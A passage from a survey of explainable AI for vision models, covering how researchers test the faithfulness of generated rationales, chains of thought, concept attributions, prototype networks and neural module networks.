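To check the use of T5 as the observer, three of the researchers made the same predictions for 600 examples. Their judgements had a rank correlation with T5's of 0.53 on leakage but only 0.29 on the example-level scores, so LAS is a rough measure of what a person would learn from a reason.

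A reason can get a high LAS score without being faithful. If a model answers "loading" because of the yellow lines, a sentence about a crate may still help an observer predict that answer for every photograph that shows both. LAS would fall only if the test included enough photographs in which the lines and the crate pointed to different answers.

### Noise and shared inputs

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, looked inside the model instead. They also used T5 on the same two tasks, with text alone. They compared a joint model, which produces the answer and the reason together, with a pipeline in which one network writes a reason and a second chooses the answer without the original input.

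The pipeline's second network receives only the reason and the list of possible answers, but this does not guarantee faithfulness, because the first network's choice of what to write remains unexplained. Reasons are also often incomplete without the question. On one version of CommonsenseQA, a network given only the human reason and the answer choices was right 84.84 percent of the time, while one also given the question reached 90.42 percent. With reasons from the pipeline's first network, accuracy fell to 53.47 percent.

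A joint model avoids these problems but could learn to answer and to write good reasons as two separate skills. Wiegreffe and colleagues proposed two tests for this. In the robustness test, they added increasing random noise to the input vectors and recorded when the answers and the reasons failed. If one stayed stable while the other failed, the two couldn't be closely connected. For CommonsenseQA, both stayed stable up to a noise variance of about 15 and failed by 20. Asked what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do, the model answered "have fun" with a sensible reason at a variance of 15. At 20, it produced neither a usable answer nor a valid reason.

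The feature importance test used gradients to find the words that mattered most for the answer, removed the top 10, 20 or 30 percent, retrained the model and measured the quality of its reasons. It then did the reverse, removing the words that mattered most for the reason and measuring the accuracy of the answers. In both directions, removing these words lowered the scores more than removing random ones.

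The joint models passed both tests, which Wiegreffe and colleagues describe as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The noise test is easier to pass, because two unrelated networks might fail at about the same noise level once the input becomes unreadable. The other test is more specific, but two unrelated networks could also both need a question's content words more than random words. Retraining adds the same uncertainty as in ROAR, because the retrained model may use different evidence.

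Wiegreffe and colleagues note that Wu and Mooney had already trained a model so that the inputs important to its answer would match those important to its explanation. A model trained that way should do well on the second test, so a pass would be weaker evidence than it is for a model trained only to answer and explain.

### Judging reasons with and without the photograph

Tests on text don't show whether a reason depends on an image. In *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning* (2020), Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues examined this for three visual tasks. They adapted GPT-2, a pretrained model that continues a text, by adding information from networks that detect objects, identify the main activity or infer people's intentions. Their baseline was a version without visual information.

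Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each reason supported the answer, once with the photograph and once without it. They also judged whether the reason avoided mentioning things unrelated to the image, a quality the researchers call visual fidelity. The table gives average percentages of favourable judgements. VCR contains commonsense questions about film scenes, and VQA-E contains ordinary visual questions. For each task, the table shows the visual model whose reasons did best when workers could see the photograph.

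| Task and source of the reasons | Supports the answer, photograph shown | Supports the answer, photograph hidden | Visual fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCR, text-only GPT-2 | 53.14 | 70.63 | 61.07 |
| VCR, best visual model | 60.93 | 73.91 | 70.22 |
| VCR, people | 87.16 | 90.71 | 91.67 |
| VQA-E, text-only GPT-2 | 47.20 | 68.27 | 52.40 |
| VQA-E, best visual model | 63.33 | 69.47 | 71.47 |
| VQA-E, reference reasons | 66.53 | 64.27 | 89.20 |

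Workers accepted about 71 percent of the text-only model's reasons for VCR when they couldn't see the photograph, but only 53 percent when they could. A fluent reason can therefore seem better than it is to someone who can't check it. Visual information helped on both tasks. The near-human result on VQA-E is less impressive than it looks, because software had extracted the reference reasons from captions and workers often found them poor.

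These results concern how plausible the reasons are and how well they match the image. Marasović and colleagues supplied the correct answer and asked the model only to justify it, so the model made no decision to which the reason could be faithful. They recommend that later work produce the answer and the reason in one system and aim for faithfulness.

*e-ViL* (2021) compared four models under the same rules on VQA-X, VCR and e-SNLI-VE, a dataset of more than 430,000 examples in which a model decides whether a sentence is true of an image. The models were PJ-X, Wu and Mooney's 2018 system, the model by Marasović and colleagues, and a new one that combines GPT-2 with UNITER, a transformer for images and text. The new model beat the others by a large margin on all three datasets.

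For each model and dataset, three people rated the reasons for 300 correct answers. They chose "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" or "no" when asked whether the reason justified the answer, which counted as 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The overall score multiplies the average rating by the model's accuracy on the task:

S_O = S_T × S_E

A model with an accuracy of 0.80 and an average rating of 0.75 would score 0.60. This prevents a model from ranking high with a few good reasons and many wrong answers. But it also gives every reason for a wrong answer a value of zero, on the assumption that such a reason is always false, when it could be a true account of how the model reached that answer. "Because there are yellow lines on the ground" would be useful to read next to a wrong answer of "loading", yet it would add nothing to the score. The ranking shows which models write reasons that people accept for correct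 answers, but it doesn't measure faithfulness.

### Models that answer and explain in one text

PJ-X needed a separate network to write its explanations. NLX-GPT, which Sammani and colleagues published in 2022, writes the answer and the reason as one string, "the answer is … because …". According to *The Illusion of Competence*, it combines the image encoder of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, with a smaller version of GPT-2. The same weights produce the answer and the reason, but the model writes the answer first, so the answer can't depend on the words after "because", although they can depend on it.

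Current vision-language models often write their reasoning before their answer, a practice known as chain of thought. The reasoning can influence the answer because the model processes it as input when generating the answer. Researchers have to test whether it does, since a model may give the same answer regardless of the reasoning it wrote.

In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) adapted self-consistency tests from text models to vision-language models, covering both explanations written after the answer and chains of thought. Most of the models they tested were less self-consistent than text-only models. They also found that text contributed more to the output than the image did in every task, but the image contributed significantly more to explanations than to answers, and this difference was larger for chains of thought.

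Because of that difference, a model may describe the photograph in detail when explaining an answer that depended more on the wording of the question. The finding concerns only the image's total contribution, so it doesn't show that a particular explanation cites the wrong object.

A more direct test changes the reasoning and measures whether the answer changes with it. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, ran this test on models that reason with both text and visual material. They altered the visual and textual steps separately and found that the visual steps were unfaithful. They attribute this to training that rewards a model for including visual steps, whether or not those steps are correct. They propose instead rewarding visual material that is enough on its own to reach the correct answer and contains as little else as possible. This substantially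 improved their measures of visual faithfulness. Those measures include a second model's rating of whether the visual material is relevant and sufficient, which shows that the evidence is present but not that the first model used it.

Researchers can also change the input and check whether the stated reason mentions the change. If a caption pasted onto the truck photograph changes the answer from "loading" to "parking", a faithful explanation should mention the caption. Omitting it is strong evidence that the explanation is incomplete, but mentioning it is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a model may list whatever it detects in the picture. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) limits this problem in one version of its prompt by telling the model to mention only objects relevant to the decision. The model then answers in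 a second step, with its explanation still in context.

*When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that chains of thought rarely mention biases that come from the image, compared with explicit cues in the text. It also points out that existing benchmarks use questions with correct answers, so a mismatch between reasoning and answer may come from the difficulty of the question rather than from unfaithful reasoning. To avoid this problem, the paper compares a model's behaviour with rules the model has stated. It finds that people follow their own rules but vision-language models do not, so a user who relied on such a rule would mispredict what the model does with the next image.

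## Explanations by parts, attributes and named concepts

A generated explanation can mention a wheel even if nothing in the answering model responds to wheels. Several groups therefore tried to match values inside the network to objects, parts or attributes that people could recognise. Some of their methods only name a value, while others also test whether changing it alters the output, which is better evidence that the network uses it.

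### Naming single units

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared the regions where a unit is strongly active with regions that people had labelled. A unit here is one filter in a convolutional layer, together with its feature map. The paper lists no XAI grant, but a longer version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), does. The researchers worked at MIT, a partner in the Raytheon BBN team.

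The labels come from Broden, a dataset that combines several collections of photographs labelled with objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's feature map.
2. Choose a threshold that only 0.5 percent of the unit's values exceed, across all images and positions.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
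4. For each concept, calculate the overlap of the marked and labelled pixels as intersection over union, the measure D-RISE uses for boxes. Add up the counts over all images before dividing.
5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest overlap, provided that it is above 0.04.

Suppose there are only two photographs, and the concept is "wheel".

| | Marked pixels | Wheel pixels | Both | Either or both |
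|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | 100 | 300 | 60 | 340 |
| Photograph 2 | 50 | 200 | 10 | 240 |
| Total | 150 | 500 | 70 | 580 |

The overlap is 70 / 580 = 0.12, so the unit counts as a wheel detector. The threshold is lenient, since marked and labelled regions of the same size would pass with only about 8 percent of each in common. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed how many units got names but not how the networks ranked.

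Mechanical Turk raters checked the names that Network Dissection gave to units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They confirmed an existing human description for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer. For those units, they accepted 71 percent of the automatic names and 91 percent of the human descriptions. In the first layer the figures were 37 and 82 percent, partly because Broden, the labelled dataset that supplies the names, has few suitable words for simple colours and textures. A unit that responds to something absent from Broden can't get the right name.

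A unit can also respond to much more than its single name describes. In GoogLeNet, another image classifier, one unit responded to both horses and dogs, and a second to both white ellipsoids and jets. If the overlap with "truck" in the example were 0.07, the unit would meet the threshold for both "wheel" and "truck", but the method would keep only "wheel". Bau and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that a concept often corresponds to a combination of several units.

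To test whether single units are special, they used a rotation to replace the 256 units with random mixtures of them. The number of distinct concepts detected fell by 80 percent, so single units are much easier to name than arbitrary mixtures. But a network that undoes the rotation in its next layer gives exactly the same outputs as the original, so two networks can behave identically and still differ greatly in how many named units they have.

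The overlap also does not measure how a unit affects the later layers. A wheel detector might have almost no effect on the score for "truck".

### Splitting a class score into concepts

*Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) connected named concepts to the class score. The method is simplest for networks that average each final feature map to get a vector a, then compute the class score as wᵀa + b, where w and b are the learned weights and bias for that class. The XAI program partly funded this work.

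The researchers first trained a linear classifier for each of 660 objects and parts from Broden, to detect the concept at each position in the final feature maps. The classifier's weights, after normalisation, give a direction q for the concept, which can combine many units. A search then adds concepts one at a time, choosing the one that best helps to rebuild w and allowing only positive coefficients s:

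w = s₁q₁ + … + sₙqₙ + r

The remainder r is the part of w that the chosen concepts don't reproduce. Multiplying by a splits the score in the same way:

score = s₁q₁ᵀa + … + sₙqₙᵀa + rᵀa + b

Suppose the weights for "freight yard" are (4, 3, 2), the direction for "crate" is (1, 0, 0) and the direction for "truck" is (0, 1, 0). The coefficients are then 4 and 3, and the remainder is (0, 0, 2). For a photograph with a = (2, 1, 3), crates contribute 8 points, trucks contribute 3 and the remainder contributes 6. If b is zero, these are 47, 18 and 35 percent of the score. Computing each term separately at every position gives a heatmap for each concept.

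For one photograph of a topiary garden, "hedge" contributed 20.99 percent, "palm" 7.57 percent and five other concepts smaller amounts, which left 45.97 percent unexplained. The method also revealed suspicious evidence, such as "airplane" being among the main contributions when VGG16 correctly recognised a crosswalk.

The terms and the remainder add up exactly to the score, so a user can see how much of it the named concepts leave out. The mean remainder for the scene classifier ResNet50 was 65.9 percent. Zhou and colleagues warn that even a huge dictionary might not eliminate the remainder, since networks may use visual features that match no human concept.

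The concepts' names are less certain than the sums of their contributions to the score. If crates in the training images usually stand near yellow lines, the "crate" classifier may learn a direction that also responds to the lines. That direction would still contribute to the score, but its name would be wrong. The concept classifiers also varied in quality, with a mean average precision of 0.804 on ResNet50's features and 0.625 on AlexNet's.

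On Mechanical Turk, raters compared two explanations of the same prediction, with 200 comparisons for each network and pair of methods. On average, they found the decomposition more reasonable than CAM, Grad-CAM or the names from Network Dissection. In a second study, raters compared explanations from two networks that had given the same answer. They could tell that ResNet50 was more trustworthy than three weaker networks about equally well with Grad-CAM and with the decomposition. This study is more useful than the first, which measured plausibility, but like the Grad-CAM study of VGG-16 and AlexNet, it included no inaccurate network with convincing explanations.

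### Switching concepts off

Charles River Analytics intervened on the network. In a study funded by the XAI program, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, built causal models of classifiers for birds and pedestrians. They proceeded as follows:

1. Insert an autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, at three or four layers of the classifier. The compressed version is a set of maps, which serve as the concepts.
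2. Train each autoencoder so that the classifier's output probabilities hardly change when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. Additional terms in the loss favour smooth maps that are mostly zero.
3. Run many images through the network, setting each concept map to zero with a probability of 0.1, and record what happens in later layers and at the output.
4. Reduce each map to "high" or "low" and fit a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of each variable depends on others. Here each layer's concepts depend on those of the layer before.

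The effect of setting a concept to the value x is

effect(x) = P(output | do(concept = x)) − P(output)

where "do" means that someone set the value instead of merely observing it. The expected effect averages this over the values the concept probably had, given what the researchers observed. Suppose a concept is high half the time, and the probability of "pedestrian" is 0.9 when someone sets it high and 0.5 when someone sets it low. Without intervention the probability is 0.7, so the effects are +0.2 and −0.2. If the network has answered "pedestrian", and nothing else influences both the concept and the output, the concept was high with a probability of 0.45 / 0.70 = 0.64. The expected effect is 0.64 × 0.2 − 0.36 × 0.2, or about 0.06.

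In a VGG16 trained on pedestrian photographs, intervention gave an expected effect of 0.097 for a map that followed a person's outline and 0.0007 for a map that responded to feet. This suggests that the foot map hardly mattered. A method based on overlap could easily have named a "foot" unit and left users to assume that it mattered, because feet and pedestrians appear together.

The researchers still named the concepts themselves, by looking at each map beside images with similar maps. The concept with the largest effect, 0.175, has only a number in the results, not a name. The method measures effects in a network with autoencoders inserted. It also reduces each map to high or low, which discards the position of whatever the map detected. Harradon and colleagues argue that altering the compressed maps keeps the activations more realistic than altering them directly, but switching off a whole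 map could still produce a state that no photograph would. They report no user study and no test of how well the causal model predicts the result of new interventions. Gunning and Aha describe a more ambitious version of the approach, which looks for concepts that users define and presents the concepts' effects as a narrative.

### Replacing part of one bird with part of another

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses a pair of image regions to explain why a network chose one species over another. Suppose the network classifies one photograph as a crested auklet and another as a red-faced cormorant. The method finds a region in each photograph so that replacing the first region with the second raises the probability of "cormorant" the most. Here, both regions contain a beak.

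The method replaces features in the last feature maps, which have 7 × 7 cells for VGG-16. It copies the features of one cormorant cell into one auklet cell and runs the remaining layers. It tries all 49 × 49 = 2,401 pairs, keeps the best and repeats the search until the predicted class changes. This took 5.3 replacements on average when the second species was similar to the first, and 7.4 when it was chosen at random. The single pair of regions in the paper's bird examples is therefore usually the most influential replacement, but not enough by itself to change the predicted class.

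Goyal and colleagues call their explanations faithful by design because the classifier evaluates every replacement. This is an advantage over Hendricks and colleagues' sentences about missing features. However, features combined from two birds may not correspond to any possible photograph, which raises the same doubt as masked images. Each cell also contains information about its surroundings, so pasting the cormorant's beak into the photograph might have a different effect from replacing the cell's features.

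The selected regions were on the bird 97 percent of the time, but the two regions showed the same body part only 20 percent of the time. In one case the search replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) requires the two regions to contain the same part and uses several photographs of the other species. It reports explanations that are 27 percent more consistent in matching body parts and about ten times faster to compute.

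### What the bird-teaching study measured

Goyal and colleagues also used the explanations to teach people. In each session, a participant used nine training photographs to learn to tell two species apart. After a wrong choice, the participant was told only that it was wrong, saw a Grad-CAM map, or saw the pair of regions that distinguished the species. The participant then classified five test photographs without examples or feedback.

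Mean test accuracy was 78.77 percent with the paired regions, 74.29 percent with Grad-CAM and 71.09 percent with no explanation. The participants were 26 graduate students in machine learning, who completed about six sessions each and gave roughly 800 test answers across the three conditions. The advantage over no explanation was significant only at the 87 percent confidence level, and the advantage over Grad-CAM only at 51 percent. Researchers usually require 95 percent. Goyal and colleagues say the comparison with Grad-CAM needs further study.

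In their account of the Raytheon BBN project, Ferguson and colleagues repeat this work's three accuracies without the confidence levels and conclude that the paired regions were more effective. The data are too weak to support that conclusion. In a smaller study of nine people who knew nothing about machine learning, accuracy was also higher with the paired regions, at 72.4 percent compared with 61.7 percent without them.

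Even a large and certain gain would be evidence that participants learned about birds, not about the network, because they had to identify the correct species and never had to predict the network's answer. If the network distinguished two species partly by the water behind them, marking the water would describe the network correctly but might teach people a bad rule. A map that marked the beak, which the network had not used, could produce better scores. Ferguson and colleagues describe the aim as teaching people about the world rather than about the machine learning system.

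To teach learners, Goyal and colleagues had drawn boxes on full photographs. *SCOUT* (2020) instead showed only the decisive regions, so learners couldn't pick up differences from the rest of the image. This makes it clearer whether the regions help, but the test still uses photographs of birds.

### Fault-lines

A pair of regions doesn't show which property matters, because the beak's colour and shape lie in the same place. *CoCoX* (Akula, Wang and Zhu, 2020), a method from the UCLA team, instead looks for the smallest set of concepts to add to an image or delete from it so that the network assigns another specified class. The paper calls this set a fault-line. *CX-ToM* (2021), which places fault-lines in a dialogue with the user, gives the example of changing an image's class from "goat" to "sheep" by adding wool and removing the beard and horns.

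Suppose the score for "goat" is 5 points above the score for "sheep". Adding wool closes 3 points of the gap, removing the horns 2 and removing the beard 1. If the effects add up, no two changes are enough to put "sheep" ahead, so the fault-line contains all three. In a real network, the effects may depend on one another, and several sets may work. *CX-ToM* picks the one it calculates to be optimal. It also notes that a fault-line covers only the most critical features, so a concept missing from it may still have influenced the score.

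Akula and colleagues report that CoCoX significantly outperformed the best existing explanation methods, and *CX-ToM* claims that fault-lines are better than attention-based explanations. The most important test of faithfulness is whether the named change produces the other class. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) objects that CoCoX did nothing to ensure that its counterfactual concepts were valid. It adds constraints to ensure this, and applies its method to errors such as a zebra misclassified as an African hunting dog. The method can also analyse a batch of images together, which helps a developer see whether a mistake is systematic.

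That method starts from a library of concepts defined in advance, so it can't report a cause outside the library. CoCoX instead extracts its concepts from a set of input images, according to XAITK's *Fault-Line Image Explanations*. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) also uses automatically extracted concepts to explain a network's choice between two classes. Automatic extraction can find evidence that nobody thought to label, but a person then has to decide what each extracted concept represents, and may call something "wool" that the network detects by its texture or colour.

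### Networks that compare parts with examples

The methods so far explain an already trained network. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a prototypical part network that has the comparison with known parts built into the classifier. ProtoPNet came from outside the XAI program, with a grant from MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each bird species. Each prototype is a vector of the same length as one cell of the final 7 × 7 feature maps. Training pulls each image's features towards a prototype of its own species and pushes them away from those of other species. Each prototype is then replaced with the nearest cell from a training photograph of its species, so users can see the patch it came from.

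To classify a new photograph, ProtoPNet measures the squared distance d² between each prototype and each cell, and turns it into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

If the constant ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.01 gives a similarity of 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.69. Each prototype's score is its highest similarity to any part of the image, and each species' score is a weighted sum of the prototype scores. One photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.499 to a prototypical head and 4.392 to a prototypical wing. The explanation shows the prototype patches, the image regions that match them and the points that each match adds to the species' score.

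On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below to 2.9 points above that of the same network without prototypes. Combining three ProtoPNets gave 84.8 percent accuracy, close to the best networks of the time, but this left 30 prototypes per species to inspect. The trade-off between accuracy and explainability shown in DARPA's chart was therefore small in this case.

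Chen and colleagues emphasise that the network actually uses these explanations to classify. The similarity scores are used this way, unlike a heatmap from Grad-CAM or a sentence from a second network. But "this looks like that" also implies that people can see the similarity between the two patches, which the architecture doesn't ensure.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested that implication in two ways. First, they added noise to bird photographs, changing each pixel by at most about 3 percent of the brightness range. People could not see the noise, and it did not change the predicted species. But a prototype of a bird's head now matched the bird's stomach, in one case with a higher similarity than it had with the real head.

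The second experiment is closer to ordinary use because it does not depend on noise designed by an attacker. The researchers compressed the images of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files and trained a ProtoPNet on the mixed set. When they replaced compressed test images of those species with the uncompressed versions, the similarity to the best-matching prototype dropped sharply, although the two versions looked almost the same. The network had learned to use traces of compression, but its explanation did not reveal this because it showed only two similar-looking parts of birds.

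Most of the evidence is example images, but it is enough to show that a visible resemblance can misrepresent what the model computed. Hoffmann and colleagues present their results as a call for caution and don't dispute that prototypes are useful. They found that training on deliberately disturbed images makes the matches more stable but lowers accuracy somewhat. They worry most about medical images, where a user may not notice that a match is absurd.

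Others have tried to make the shared property clearer. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a second explanation for each prototype after training. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows several training patches for one prototype, with comparable accuracy. If all the patches have the same shade of blue but different shapes, a user can infer that the colour matters. Extra patches would help less with the compressed photographs, because people can hardly see the traces the patches share.

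## Question answering by a sequence of small networks

ProtoPNet makes one step of its computation visible, the comparison of image regions with known parts. Neural module networks make each step visible when a question takes several steps to answer. They turn the question into a layout, a plan of which small networks, called modules, to run and how to connect them. For example, one module might find the trucks, another might shift attention to whatever is beside them, and a third might count those objects. Each module passes an attention map or an answer to the next, so a user can inspect every intermediate result.

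Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues at Berkeley introduced the design in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (2015). DARPA was among their funders, but its XAI program began 18 months later.

### One question, module by module

Andreas and colleagues used a standard grammar parser to turn questions into layouts. "Is there a red shape above a circle?" becomes

measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle])))

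The word in square brackets selects the module's weights. Suppose the picture has only three cells, with a red square at the top, a blue circle in the middle and a green triangle at the bottom. The modules might then produce these values:

| Module | Input | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attend[red] | Image | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| attend[circle] | Image | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| re-attend[above] | Map for "circle" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
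| combine[and] | Map for "red" and shifted map | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |

Here, combine[and] keeps the smaller of the two values in each cell. The last module, measure[is], receives only the combined map and outputs "yes" because one value is high. For questions about a property, such as colour, the last module is classify, which also receives the image.

The modules learn these behaviours during training. Andreas and colleagues call the module names "a notational convenience" because attend[circle] starts as an untrained network and learns only from whether the final answers are right. They expect attend[circle] to specialise in circles because the same module appears in the layouts of many different questions.

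On SHAPES, a set of 244 yes-or-no questions about simple coloured shapes, the modules answered 90.6 percent correctly, compared with 65.3 percent for a network without modules. On ordinary photographs from the VQA dataset, the modules alone reached only 42.7 percent, less than the 48.8 percent of an LSTM given only the question. The full system, which averages the modules' answer probabilities with those of such an LSTM, reached 54.8 percent. The attention maps therefore explain only part of the full system, because the LSTM can change the answer without changing the maps.

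### Learning the layout

The parser often picked up irrelevant words in complex questions. *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (2016) trained a layout predictor together with the modules, but the predictor could choose only among a few layouts derived from a parser. The End-to-End Module Network (N2NMN), which Hu, Andreas and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Reason* (2017), no longer needed a parser when answering questions. One LSTM reads the question and another outputs the layout as a sequence of module names. Attention weights over the question's words determine what each module looks for. To count the other things of the same size as a matte green ball, the network finds the ball, moves its attention to the four other objects of that size, and counts them.

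A layout is a series of discrete choices, so it has no gradient, and Hu and colleagues trained the network that generates layouts with the same kind of reinforcement learning as the bird model. This worked much better if the network first learned to copy expert layouts. They tested it on CLEVR, a dataset of questions about computer-generated scenes in which each question comes with a program that answers it, and used hand-written rules to convert these programs into expert layouts. Accuracy was 69.0 percent without expert layouts, 78.9 percent after copying them, and 83.7 percent when the network then used reinforcement learning to search for better ones.

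One example suggests that the modules did not keep strictly to their own steps. A find module meant to locate a metallic red thing also gave weight to the word "right", apparently because a later module would search to the right of that object, and so it concentrated on the left half of the image. Hu and colleagues present this as an advantage of learned attention, and it may well help accuracy, but a user who reads "find the metallic red thing" would expect a search of the whole image.

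This paper appeared a month before the XAI program began and acknowledges DARPA without naming a program. Gunning and Aha cite it for the "explicit structural interpretation" that makes the Berkeley team's system understandable.

### Running every module at once

Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, partly funded by the XAI program, made the choice of module differentiable. At each step, their Stack-NMN runs all its modules and averages the results, using weights that a controller computes from the question:

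A⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Σₘ wₘ⁽ᵗ⁾ Aₘ⁽ᵗ⁾

Aₘ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the memory of attention maps after module m has run at step t, and the weights wₘ⁽ᵗ⁾ add up to 1. If find has a weight of 0.98 and gives a cell 0.9, while relocate has a weight of 0.02 and gives it 0.1, the cell's weighted average is 0.884. The memory is a stack, so a module takes the most recently stored maps as input (two for a comparison) and puts its result on top. Every operation has a gradient, so the network can learn layouts from the final answers by ordinary training.

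A user sees only the module with the largest weight at each step, which would be misleading if the weights were spread out. The average spread corresponded to more than 98 percent of the weight on one module, even without expert layouts. Keeping only the top module at each step reduced accuracy by less than four percentage points.

The table gives accuracy on CLEVR in percent. PG+EE and TbD are two other modular networks.

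| Model | With expert layouts | Without expert layouts |
|---|---|---|
| N2NMN | 83.7 | 69.0 |
| PG+EE | 96.9 | Training fails |
| TbD | 99.1 | Not supported |
| Stack-NMN | 96.5 | 93.0 |

On the second version of the VQA dataset, Stack-NMN scored 64.0 percent with expert layouts and 64.1 percent without them, while N2NMN scored 63.3 percent with expert layouts. Layouts matter less on this dataset because its questions depend more on recognising things than on combining steps.

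### Clear steps and foreseeable failures

Researchers had often called modular networks interpretable without testing this on people. Hu and colleagues compared Stack-NMN with MAC, a network that also attends to words and image regions over several steps but uses the same general-purpose unit at every step. MAC was more accurate on CLEVR, at 98.9 percent.

In one task, people saw the attention at every step and the final answer, and rated how clear the model's reasoning was, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). In the other, they did not see the answer and had to judge whether the model had got it right. The model was right on half the examples, so guessing would score 50 percent.

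| Model | Mean clarity | Correct predictions of success or failure (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN, expert layouts | 3.47 | 54.5% (47.6–61.4) |
| Stack-NMN, no expert layouts | 3.33 | 62.5% (55.8–69.2) |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% (49.6–63.4) |

People found Stack-NMN's modular steps much clearer than MAC's. Part of the difference may come from how the steps were displayed, since Stack-NMN's have names such as "Find" and MAC always ran for 12 steps, more than Stack-NMN used on average. The prediction results are weaker, since only Stack-NMN without expert layouts was reliably above chance. Its six-point lead over MAC could easily be sampling noise, because the intervals imply only about 200 judgements per model.

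The version with the clearest steps had the lowest prediction score. Hu and colleagues suspect that it learned to output intuitive layouts by imitating the experts but solved the problem in some other way. The difference between the two versions is too small to be conclusive, but researchers can test this suspicion by checking what each module does.

### Modules that don't do what their names say

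Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, ran such a test outside the XAI program. They used NLVR2, in which a model decides whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. For "All the dogs are black", the layout counts the dogs, counts the black dogs and compares the two numbers:

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

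The basic network correctly answered "false" for one pair, but the steps it displayed were wrong. Its find module missed a dog because it had merged finding dogs with filtering them by colour.

The network builds on LXMERT, and each module gives every box proposed by an object detector a probability of belonging to its output. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should have selected. The researchers supplied the correct layouts, so any error came from the modules. They counted a box as selected if its probability exceeded 0.5, and as correct if its overlap with an expert's box, measured by intersection over union, also exceeded 0.5. The F1 score combines precision, the share of selected boxes that are correct, with recall, the share of the experts' boxes that the module found:

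F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If there are three dogs and the find module selects two boxes, one of which is correct, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.33 and F1 is 0.4. The highest possible average F1 was 0.89, because the detector did not propose a suitable box for every object.

They made three changes to the network:

- **Simpler counting.** The original count module receives image features, so it can learn to find and filter objects itself. One replacement, Sum-count, just adds up the probabilities. This forces the earlier modules to select the right boxes, but 20 boxes with a probability of 0.05 each add up to one object that isn't there. Another, Graph-count, has fewer than 300 learned parameters and discounts overlapping and improbable boxes.
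- **Training on the steps.** Before the main training, find and filter practised on a different dataset with labelled boxes.
- **Isolated words.** In a transformer, the vector for "car" in "red car" also contains information about "red", so find[car] may look only for red cars. The researchers blanked out the words that a module was not supposed to use. Before this change, find[llamas] had missed every llama in one picture, presumably because it was looking for llamas that were eating.

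| Model | Accuracy (%) | F1, all modules | F1, find |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT without modules | 71.7 | – | – |
| Original count module | 71.2 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Sum-count | 68.4 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Graph-count | 69.6 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Graph-count, isolated words | 67.3 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Graph-count, trained steps | 69.6 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Graph-count, both | 68.7 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The full set of changes raised the modules' F1 from 0.11 to 0.47, which is still only about half the maximum score. Accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points, a drop that Subramanian and colleagues call minimal.

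A module can have a low F1 score because it performs a different task from the one it is named for, or because it performs the right task badly. With the best model, find[dogs] scored 0.71 and find[safety pin] 0.05, which looks more like poor recognition of rare objects. Poor recognition harms the explanation less, because a user who sees that the module missed the safety pin learns the real reason for the wrong answer. This holds only if the later modules depend on the displayed boxes, as Graph-count does.

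The test did not include Stack-NMN, but the module that produces its answers also receives image features. Even if its map marked the two trucks correctly, Stack-NMN could still answer "loading" because of the yellow lines under their wheels.

Visual models with more faithful modules were not better at handling unfamiliar combinations of steps, and the least faithful model tended to do best. On questions about text, however, training the modules on their individual steps improved faithfulness without lowering accuracy. It also raised the F1 score of the answers on unfamiliar operations from 32.3 to 78.3.

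### Programs that call vision tools

Later systems replaced jointly trained modules with ready-made ones. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) presents VisProg, which shows the language model GPT-3 a few instructions with matching programs and has it write a program for a new instruction. VisProg then runs the program and displays the intermediate outputs as a "visual rationale". *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) has a model write ordinary Python code that calls vision models. Neither system needs further training, so its tools can't drift from their named tasks as jointly trained modules can.

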